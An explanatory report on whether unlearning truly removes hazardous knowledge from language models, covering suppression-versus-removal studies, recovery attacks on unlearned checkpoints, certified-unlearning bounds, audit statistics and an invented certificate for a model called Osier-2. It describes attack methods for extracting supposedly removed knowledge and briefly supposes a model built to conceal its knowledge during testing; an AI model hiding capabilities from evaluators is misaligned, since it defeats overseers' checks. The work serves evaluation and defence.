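# Certifying the removal of knowledge from AI models

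## What a certificate of knowledge removal would have to say

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an AI model without a chosen body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot provide it, however cleverly someone asks. A removal certificate would be a statement by an outside body that a named model lacks named knowledge, under stated conditions and for a stated time, so that a regulator need not take the developer's word for it. What an outside body could truthfully certify depends on how a model holds knowledge.

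### Knowledge in the weights

A large language model is a neural network made of layers of small computing units (neurons) joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training software runs large amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. No one enters facts directly. If the trained model can finish a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol, that ability comes from the combined effect of many weights, most of which also contribute to other abilities. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

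A model has no separate entry for each piece of knowledge that could be deleted, because the same neuron can help represent several concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Silencing neuron 1 to remove the cat would also remove the chair.

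Researchers disagree about how readable real models are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A certifier needs that guarantee, because without it an auditor cannot read through the weights and report that a subject is missing.

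### Two routes to removal

The first route is data filtering, in which the developer leaves the chosen material out of the training data. Somebody has to label the material beforehand, which is expensive across a whole training corpus, and some mislabelled text stays in. Filtering also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

Unlearning is the other route. Here the developer changes a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or abilities. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* is typical in how it defines the aim. Let θ stand for the weights of a model that a training procedure A produced from a dataset D, and let F be the forget set, the part of D that is to go. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) then asks for

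Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ A(D ∖ F),

in words, a model as close as possible to the one that the same procedure would have produced from everything except F. Since a full second training run costs too much, developers settle for an approximation. They train the existing model a little further, on a sum of two penalties: one that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and one, multiplied by a factor λ, that rises if it gets worse on the rest. A large λ protects the model's usefulness, at some cost in forgetting.

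The retrained model on the right of that formula is the natural standard for "never knew it", so a comparable model trained without the material is called a reference model. Outside auditors rarely have one. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining at this scale is generally infeasible and that the developer's datasets are closed to outsiders. A developer who did have a full-size reference model could release it and skip the unlearning.

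Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has tried a method called GRAM with the firm AE Studio. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of a model, in separate compartments for each kind of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). Only those compartments learn from the dual-use data, and the developer can remove them afterwards. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not applied GRAM to any production model.

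### Removal and suppression

An unlearned model that no longer gives the answer may have lost it, or may still contain it but not output it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second case is possible.

Just before a model picks its next word, it has a hidden state R, a long list of numbers. A final step, the decoder, multiplies R by a matrix W (and adds a constant) to give every word in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax responds only to differences between scores. Add the same amount to all of them and nothing changes. Now suppose that a sensitive fact S shows up in R as a shift along some direction v, and that W turns a shift along v into almost the same increase for every word. Let ε be the largest departure from "the same". Reisizadeh and colleagues derive two bounds on mutual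 information, which measures how far seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Z is the output word, C is the text so far, and μ is the average position along v for each value of S. N(μ) measures how widely those averages spread, and τ² is the variance of the random noise along v. The decoder's ε appears only in the first bound. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about S, but the hidden state can still contain any amount.

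That proves only that this can happen, for a single word and with noise of a convenient form. To test whether real methods behave this way, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small replacement decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models, using one part of the forget set for training and the other for testing. One question was in which year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), a common method, answered 2004. The replacement decoder, applied to the same model's hidden states three layers before the end, gave the correct year, 2005.

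### Why a low score is not yet proof

Most studies of hazardous-knowledge removal rely on one test. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. "Proxy" is meant literally: the questions stand in for dangerous capabilities and do not measure them directly. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The usual evidence of successful unlearning is a WMDP score that drops to somewhere near that figure while scores on general tests hold steady. (The test has weaknesses of its own, which are a separate matter.)

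In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested 23 public checkpoints that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. The checkpoints' scores had fallen towards chance on the standard test, in which the model picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

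The two researchers also looked for the mechanism. In the checkpoints with the best test results, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before the unlearning, and the resulting noise disrupted the calculation of the answer. With other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. In some checkpoints, undoing the changes to a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons brought back part of the knowledge, according to Inc. Russia. Restoring neurons at random did almost nothing, Infobae adds. These results are hard to explain if the knowledge had been removed.

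Shone and Dunlap say only that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Their count does not show that the other nine checkpoints lost the knowledge, since an answer that is no longer ranked first can still be recoverable by other means. They also did not measure whether any of the 14 could help someone carry out an attack, and explaining how to do that takes much more than recognising the right answer among four.

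Microsoft Research publicized the second study of that month in a blog post of 30 November, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from August. It uses TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, all invented so that a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. The team trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 200 biographies and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, which work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, did badly even on ordinary questions once the forget set grew. The team therefore attacked only the other four, which alter the weights by further training (fine-tuning).

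Those four methods looked good on TOFU's main measure, Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never saw them. The best scored 0.999 out of 1. A second language model then rewrote the questions in eight styles, trying again when an attempt failed, and a third judged how much of the true answer the unlearned model had revealed. Attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% against the model without unlearning. Attacks succeeded least often with multiple-choice wording, at 45% to 70%, so WMDP, which is a multiple-choice test, may understate how much knowledge remains.

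These percentages should be treated with caution, though. The attacks covered only 40 questions about two authors. A human checked ten of the judge's verdicts and found three wrong, two of which counted a false answer as a leak. In one of those two, the model made up an architect and a journalist as the parents of an author whose father was a florist and whose mother designed games. In the paper's featured example of a successful attack, the model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which could be guessed from the surname.

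Gupta and colleagues do not report a floor, meaning the attack rate for a model that never read the biographies, and the meaning of 72.8% depends on it. If such a model would "leak" 10% of the time, through lucky guesses and errors by the judge, then the best method left about 81% of the gap between ignorance and full knowledge in place. If the floor were 70%, only 16% of the gap would remain, and the unlearning would have mostly worked. The true floor is probably closer to 10% than to 70%, because many of the answers are so specific, but a certifier could not rely on that guess.

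The same problem turns up in other recovery tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) holds that if the unlearning was real, no method should be able to recover the knowledge. No model could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because a model can always be taught the subject again. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests come close to doing this, because they put substantial new information into the model while "recovering" the old. A fair test has to distinguish the knowledge an attacker recovered from any the attacker added. This requires running the same attack on a reference model and limiting what the attacker may supply.

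### The blanks

A certifier therefore has to specify at least six things before anyone can check the claim "This model does not know how to make a bioweapon."

People want to remove a subject, but unlearning methods work on samples. Qiu and colleagues describe the usual workaround, building a set of texts or questions that represents the subject and unlearning those. To specify which knowledge was removed, the certifier has to name both the subject and the questions that represent it, and say what score counts as absence.

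The certificate would have to specify which checkpoint was tested. If a few dozen neurons can make the difference between a pass and a fail, a finding about one set of weights does not apply to a slightly different set.

A certificate would have to specify which attacker it covers and what resources that attacker has. The models in both studies passed when an examiner asked plainly but did much worse when somebody tried harder to extract the knowledge. The useful measure is how much data, computing, money and skill an attacker would need to restore the knowledge to a stated level, which depends heavily on whether the attacker can get hold of the weights.

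A certificate would have to state how confident the certifier is. The certifier should keep statistical error separate from uncertainty about attacks that nobody thought of trying, because using more test questions reduces only the statistical error.

The certificate would have to state a validity period, because a better test can change the verdict on a model that hasn't changed. Those 23 checkpoints had the same weights in the standard test and the new one, but the verdict changed for 14 of them.

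The certificate would have to say who vouches for each claim. A laboratory can vouch for the tests it ran, but it usually cannot say what was in the training data. For that, readers must rely on the developer, whatever the law may require of the laboratory or the developer.

An invented case shows what the filled-in form might look like. A company called Pellworth trains Osier-2, a model with 30 billion weights, on unfiltered text and sells access to it through an online service. Pellworth then applies unlearning to the model's knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous and asks for a certificate.

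| Blank | Entry for Osier-2 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Practical knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible or more lethal, as represented by 400 confidential questions from outside virologists. Absence means a score, after every recovery attempt, no more than 5 percentage points above the reference model's under the same attempts. General virology is out of scope. |
| Checkpoint | The weights file of 1 March 2027, identified by its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes). |
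| Attacker and budget | A paying customer who can question and fine-tune the model through Pellworth's service but cannot download it: one machine-learning engineer, four weeks, $10,000 of computing, openly published texts only. |
| Confidence | 95% for the score gap on questions of this kind. No figure for attacks that nobody tried. |
| Validity | Twelve months, or until Pellworth alters the weights or someone publishes an attack that works within the budget. |
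| Who vouches | An independent laboratory for the tests; Pellworth for its account of the training data and of the reference model. |

The weakest entry is probably the reference model. Pellworth cannot afford to train Osier-2 twice, so it trains a reference model a tenth of the size on filtered text. But a bigger model reasons and guesses better, even about things it has never read about, so the difference in size will use up some of the 5-point margin. If the margin is too small, Osier-2 could fail even with its knowledge of the subject entirely gone. If the laboratory widens the margin to be fair to Pellworth, the test could miss knowledge that remains.

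## Why data-deletion guarantees do not cover hazardous capability

Pellworth could not afford a full-size reference model for Osier-2. Certified removal, a branch of unlearning research, seems to avoid the need for one. It gives a mathematical bound on how far an unlearned model can differ from one retrained without the deleted data, and the bound holds even if nobody does the retraining. Researchers developed it for privacy. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data.

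### The bound and its symbols

As before, A is the training procedure, D the dataset and F the forget set. An unlearning procedure starts from the trained model A(D) and produces the unlearned model. Running A on D ∖ F would produce the retrained one. In the form given by *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026), two inequalities must hold for every set T of possible models:

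Pr[unlearned model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ T] + δ

Pr[retrained model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model ∈ T] + δ

The definition uses probabilities because training and unlearning both involve chance, so each procedure yields a distribution of possible models. T can be any set of models, such as all those that score above 60% on the biology questions in WMDP. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of 22,000. δ is a small allowance, often around 0.00001, for cases in which the ratio exceeds this limit. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out.

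This guarantee is strong because it holds for any choice of T. Suppose a retrained model would score above 60% on a test one time in a thousand. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model would do so at most about 2.7 times in a thousand. The same formula limits the success rate of any future test or attack, because the outcome still depends on the weights. Benchmark scores provide no comparable guarantee. However, the bound applies to the unlearning procedure rather than to a single checkpoint, which is one reason some researchers hold that an auditor can audit only the algorithm.

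### How noise closes the gap

Most methods move the weights close to where retraining would have put them and then add random noise to cover the remaining distance. If the unlearned and retrained weights lie at most Δ apart, it is enough, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, to add bell-curve noise to every weight with a standard deviation of

σ ≥ Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

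At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise comes to about 4.8 Δ for each weight. The total length of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Osier-2 has 30 billion weights, so the total noise would be about 840,000 times as long as Δ, the distance it has to hide. The same square root appears in the error bound of *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026). A model could still work after this only if Δ were extremely small.

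Getting close is easiest when the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting some data shifts the bottom of the bowl. Newton's method estimates the new position from the slope ∇L of the loss on the remaining data and its curvature G:

new weights = old weights − G⁻¹ ∇L.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses one such step for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest machine learning models. The step rarely reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and the remaining slope could reveal information about the deleted record. The developer masks this slope by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

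Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, proved that a model with about as many weights as training records needs at least two steps to forget even one record accurately, and more if the number of deletions grows with the dataset. That still takes less computation than retraining, which took between 4 and 20 steps in their experiments. But their proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

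*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes no assumptions about the loss. Earlier methods for neural networks required a smooth loss, and most also required a measure of its smoothness, which is hard to compute for a modern network. The new method shrinks the original weights to fit within a fixed radius, then fine-tunes on the retained data alone, limiting the size of every step and adding noise each time. None of these steps uses the forget set, so each one can only obscure whatever trace of it remains.

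The team tested tiny networks, including one with about 4,000 weights that read handwritten digits and another with 20,000 that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They deleted a random tenth of the data at ε = 1. The photograph classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase, then recovered with ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 50% after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. On a harder dataset with a hundred classes, unlearning took 32 passes and retraining took 34. In that test, the team unlearned only the last few layers of the model. They certified the whole model because the earlier layers had been trained on public images, without the forget set. That reasoning would not work for certifying the removal of hazardous knowledge, because the layers trained on public data may contain that knowledge.

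*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) argues that accuracy suffers so much because a worst-case certificate must hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If the procedure produces a usable model from random weights one time in a hundred, then at ε = 1 it can produce one from fully trained weights at most 2.7 times in a hundred. Under a tight certificate of this kind, the procedure can therefore make little use of the original training.

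*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers built nearly all of these data-deletion methods for models that sort inputs into classes, and that the methods don't carry over directly to models that generate text or images.

### Thousands of documents at once

Removing a subject means removing thousands of documents, and some guarantees cover only one record at a time. Differential privacy, the technique from which certified removal takes its definition, usually works like this: noise during the original training limits how much any single record can affect the model. For k records together, Koloskova and colleagues give the conversion

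(ε, δ) → (kε, k · e^(kε) · δ).

Suppose Pellworth had trained Osier-2 this way, with a very strict ε of 0.01 and a δ of one in ten billion per document. Suppose also that a model retrained without the virology documents would have a 0.1% chance of passing some test of dangerous knowledge. The guarantee then limits Osier-2's chance of passing as follows.

| Documents in the forget set | ε for the whole set | Largest ratio, e^ε | Osier-2's chance of passing is at most |
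|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.101% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 500 | 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 700 | 7 | 1,097 | 100% (no limit) |

The guarantee gives no assurance for more than about 690 documents. Pellworth could choose an even smaller ε per document, but the variance of the noise grows at least as fast as the square of k. In Koloskova and colleagues' hundred-class test, a network trained with this kind of noise never got above 20% accuracy, even at an ε of 50.

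A guarantee for the whole forget set avoids this conversion, but it too usually requires much more noise for large deletions. For strongly convex losses, the distance bound in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) grows with the square of the number of deleted records, so deleting ten times as many requires a hundred times the noise. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Zou and colleagues, the noise after two Newton steps grows with the cube of that number. The noise in Koloskova's method doesn't depend on the number of deleted records, but only because it is large enough to hide any change within the radius.

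### Checking a claimed ε

A regulator might want to test whether a developer's ε is true. In July, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) published a way to do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. For methods that come with a certificate, they split the candidate data into six batches. In each run, they trained a network on three randomly chosen batches plus the retained data, unlearned the three batches, and had a program guess from the resulting network which three they had used. If the program guesses better than chance over many runs, some trace of the unlearned data has survived, and a theorem converts the program's success rate into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

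The audit covered one version of the Koloskova method at settings with a certified ε as high as 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The audit's lower bound was still close to zero at every setting. The method may forget far better than its certificate guarantees, or the attack may be weak, and the audit cannot show which. Even correct guesses about all six batches in all 100 runs would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2 under the published formula. On simple convex problems, the lower bound came closer to the certified figure, at about 2.5 against a certified ε of 10.

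High readings are more informative, because an audit can expose a false certificate but cannot confirm a true one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested one Newton-type method on a neural network, although the method's proof holds only for convex losses. With a randomly chosen forget set, the audit found that ε was at least 142.5, so the certificate did not apply there. With a forget set drawn from mostly separate image classes, the lower bound was 10. The six-batch version of the audit takes about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning for each setting, which makes it impractical for Osier-2.

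Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that an evaluator can repeat it without the deleted records and use the result as a reference model. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records each, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same base models on only 800 of them. The second set served as reference models for deleting the other 200 records. Before judging any unlearning method, the researchers used these models to check a common test, which measures how well a model's prediction errors separate the deleted records from records it never saw. Evaluators take a score near 0.5, which is chance, as a sign of forgetting. The reference models scored about 0.47 on research abstracts, but 0.12 and 0.26 on books, so both would have failed the test on books even though neither had seen the deleted records in fine-tuning. The comparison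 books came from a different pool than the deleted ones. When the researchers used comparison books from the same pool for one of the models, its score moved from 0.26 to 0.52.

They then tested three common unlearning methods on the abstracts, where the test worked. To pass, a model had to score near chance, show at least half of retraining's effect on the deleted records with little effect on the retained ones, and predict other text at most 10% worse. No configuration passed. Some settings of gradient ascent, one of the three methods, produced scores near chance because the unlearning had badly damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose at least twelvefold on the retained text. The check covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning, so if the base model had already learned the subject in its original training, even a model that passed perfectly would still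 have that knowledge.

### Listed records and unlisted abilities

All of these bounds and audits concern records that somebody has listed. That is the right target for privacy, which is why Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues add that if a person objects to a company using their data without consent, it may not matter that the model can still infer things about them from other people's data. With weapons, the danger is that the model can still infer hazardous information from the data that remains.

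The definition can also require an unlearned model to stay dangerous. Let T be the set of models that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and suppose that 95% of retrained models would fall in T because the remaining data taught them enough. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee implies that the unlearned model falls in T at least 86% of the time. Lowering ε and δ raises this minimum towards 95%, and when both are zero the unlearned model is exactly as dangerous as a retrained one. A model with every weight set to zero contains no knowledge of viruses or anything else, but it fails the bound completely when the comparison is with ordinary retraining.

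One reason a retrained model could still have the dangerous ability is that the list of data to delete may have missed copies of the information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey. In the same way, a forget set of virology papers would miss a lecture handout or forum post that repeats their methods.

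A model can also gain a hazardous ability by combining harmless material. Bogen and colleagues argue that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A formula is still a long way from a working synthesis. Barez and colleagues likewise expect models to rebuild removed skills in chemistry and hacking from what they retain. The experimental evidence is more modest. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model worked out that the city was Paris, which the text never stated, and could answer questions about it. But the text consisted entirely of clues to one famous city, and piecing together a laboratory protocol from clues scattered across the web would be much harder.

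Lastly, the user can supply the missing text. If somebody pastes a deleted paper into the prompt, the model can reason about it for the rest of the conversation as if the unlearning had never happened. Bogen and colleagues also imagine a user who already has a recipe and needs help with one step he doesn't understand, where the explanation might be harmless by itself.

Bogen and colleagues trace the failures of unlearning to five mismatches between the method and the policies it is supposed to serve. Suppressing an output leaves the data behind it in place, and a model may still produce the output after that data is removed. A model is also distinct from its outputs, and those outputs are distinct from what people do with them. Finally, both removal and suppression tend to damage knowledge they weren't meant to affect. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to judge whether a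 developer made reasonable efforts instead of expecting perfect results.

### A broader forget set

A defender of certified removal could reply that these examples only show that the forget set was too small. If F contained everything relevant, including the handouts and the supporting chemistry, the retrained model would have had no means of learning the subject, and a regulator would want the unlearned model to be close to it. This reasoning is sound, since if 99.9% of retrained models were safe, then at ε = 1 the unlearned model would be unsafe at most 0.27% of the time.

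The difficulty is choosing F. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer trying to stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would remove far more than intended. Deleting high-school chemistry to keep a model from helping to make weapons would have a similar problem.

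Some researchers have tried to replace the list with something more principled. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, found that deleting listed examples often leaves enough signal for a model to recover the unwanted domain. They treat the domain as a probability distribution and look for the smallest deletion that moves the remaining data far from it while staying close to the data worth keeping. On spam, toxic comments and small photographs, their method needed 15% to 72% fewer deletions than random choice. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, recast the problem as a hypothesis test on the edited data. Both approaches extend the guarantee beyond individual records, but it is still a guarantee about the data. Someone must also first supply examples that represent the unwanted domain, which is much easier for spam than for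 the biology and chemistry that could together enable a weapon.

A broad F is also harder to delete with a guarantee, because most of the bounds above require more noise or more steps as more data is deleted. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, the share of data removed is one of the main factors in the number of passes through the retained data. If F is broad enough, the developer may do better to filter the data and retrain.

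Somebody then has to show that the retrained model is safe, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Pellworth can't use its one-tenth-size reference model, because the bound compares models of the same size from the same training procedure. Experiments on other filtered models can suggest how much hazardous knowledge such a model would have, but only training it at full size would settle the question, and Pellworth cannot afford that. Copyright lawyers face a similar problem. A company accused of copying might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work and show that the output stays the same. Bogen and colleagues reject that as proof of independent creation, because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the data. They also criticize the plaintiff's opposite argument, that the output would have been different without the work, because even two models trained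 on identical data can give noticeably different outputs.

F also doesn't cover what users paste into a prompt, however broad it is. A model that never learned any biology might make poor use of a pasted protocol, but an examiner would have to test that directly.

A certificate that bounds the behaviour itself already exists for image generators. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets an upper bound on the probability that a model generates a forbidden concept, without needing a retrained model. The bound is the failure rate measured by automatic classifiers, plus allowances for sampling error and classifier error. This is much closer to what a regulator wants to know about Osier-2. However, a picture of a forbidden character is far easier to recognise than a useful hint about a virus, and the measured failure rate depends on how hard the testers tried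 to elicit the concept.

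## What failed recovery attempts can prove

A test-based certificate for Osier-2 would have the same weakness as the one for image generators. The laboratory would run many recovery attempts, and even in the best case, where all of them failed, the certifier would still have to turn those failures into a number.

### An upper limit from zero leaks

Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown probability p of getting a hazardous answer out of the model, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the coincidence less than 5% likely. The largest p that they cannot rule out solves

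(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Its confidence level is 95%, so a laboratory that always used this method would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

After 300 failed attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million failed attempts.

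If a model leaks on a fraction p of queries, the chance of at least one leak in m independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With a leak rate of 0.1% and 10,000 queries, that is 99.995%. A model that passed a test of 3,000 questions could therefore be almost certain to leak to a customer who uses a script to send 10,000 queries. The customer would still have to find about ten good answers among nearly 10,000 bad ones. This may be easy for hacking code, since he can run each program to see if it works, but checking a single virology answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

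### Asking the same question many times

A language model normally picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so asking the same question twice can give different answers. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding instead, in which the model always takes the most probable word and so repeats itself exactly. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) drew many random answers to each question and counted the leaks. Their upper limit on the leak rate also works when some recovery attempts succeed. For S leaks in n answers, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, which reduces to the formula above when S is zero. With 1,024 answers, as in several of their experiments, the limit is 0.29% for zero leaks, 0.46% for one, and about 1%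 for five.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but under random sampling the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

Partial leaks require many more answers to bound. Scholten and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the chance that an answer reveals more than a chosen share of the information. They add a margin of √(ln(20)/2n) to the observed frequency of such answers, where n is the number of answers and the confidence level is 95%. With 1,024 answers, the margin alone is 3.8%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million answers to the same question.

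Each of these limits covers one question in one wording, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. Osier-2's certificate is based on 400 questions, and if the laboratory gave each a separate 95% limit, it should expect up to 20 to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 400 limits at once, it can divide the 5% chance of error among them. A leak-rate limit of 0.1% then requires about 9,000 answers per question instead of 3,000, or 3.6 million in total.

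An attacker needs only one good answer from a batch. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. They drew 200 answers to each question and used them to estimate the result for batches of up to 128. If c of the 200 answers leak, the chance that a random batch of k contains at least one leak is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

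where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One of their experiments used the invented authors of the TOFU benchmark and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A separate program judged whether each answer implied the true one.

| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 8 answers | Leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
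| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten biographies, so its 62.2% must come from lucky guesses, hints in the questions and mistakes by the judging program. Gupta and colleagues left this floor out of their study. Measured against it, 31% of the gap between ignorance and full knowledge remained after NPO for single answers, and 47% for batches of 128. Without the floor, a rise from 20.6% to 74.5% would look far worse than it is.

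RULE, the team's own method, has a leak rate far below the floor, meaning that the model gives the true answer less often than a model that had never known it. During unlearning, RULE samples the model repeatedly and trains it against the answers that leak, which teaches it to avoid the truth. A leak rate close to zero can therefore be a sign of suppression, and a certifier who wants evidence of removal should look for a leak rate that matches the reference model's.

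The figures also show that relying on an average leak rate is risky. If NPO's 20.6% applied equally to every question, a batch of eight answers would contain a leak 84% of the time. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions leak often and others hardly ever do. A low average could hide a few questions, possibly the most important ones, that leak almost every time.

Leakage also depended heavily on sampling settings. A setting called top-p can restrict the model to its most probable words, and when it was tight, leakage on TOFU barely rose as the model gave more answers. If Pellworth lets its customers change top-p, the laboratory has to test the loosest value they can choose.

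Repeated sampling is almost useless as a test on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. On the biology part of WMDP, the NPO model's score stayed at 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It produced gibberish when they asked it to answer in its own words.

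### Repeating an attack and sampling attacks

All these numbers describe how often one kind of attempt succeeds when repeated. Even if a question fails three million times, a different wording could work on the first try. To cover other attacks with the same formula, the laboratory would have to sample the attacks themselves. Suppose it had a complete list of recovery methods, drew 20 at random and found that none worked. With n = 20, the formula gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the share of listed methods that could still succeed. Running each of the 20 a million times would not lower that limit.

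Vets use the same arithmetic to declare a herd free of infection, but they can draw animals at random from a known herd. Laboratories can't sample recovery methods at random because nobody has a complete list of them. Instead, they choose methods that are published, affordable and familiar to their staff, and developers have had time to defend against those.

Known methods also tend to succeed and fail together. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used 11 methods to attack 65 unlearned models and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. The formula gives a limit of 24% for 11 independent draws without a success. If the 11 methods counted as only three independent draws, which is a crude reading of the paper's finding, the limit would be 63%.

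An attacker doesn't choose methods at random either. He can study the model's replies, drop methods that fail and improve those that nearly work, so each query depends on the ones before it. The 14% is the chance that a randomly drawn method works, but he needs to find only one that does. The formula leaves out his skill and how much the model's replies reveal, both of which affect his chance of finding it.

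The sample cannot include an attack that nobody has discovered yet. Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the answer texts and found what a million more standard questions would not have revealed. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere, which would be false if somebody had built it to conceal its knowledge.

### An older problem in aviation

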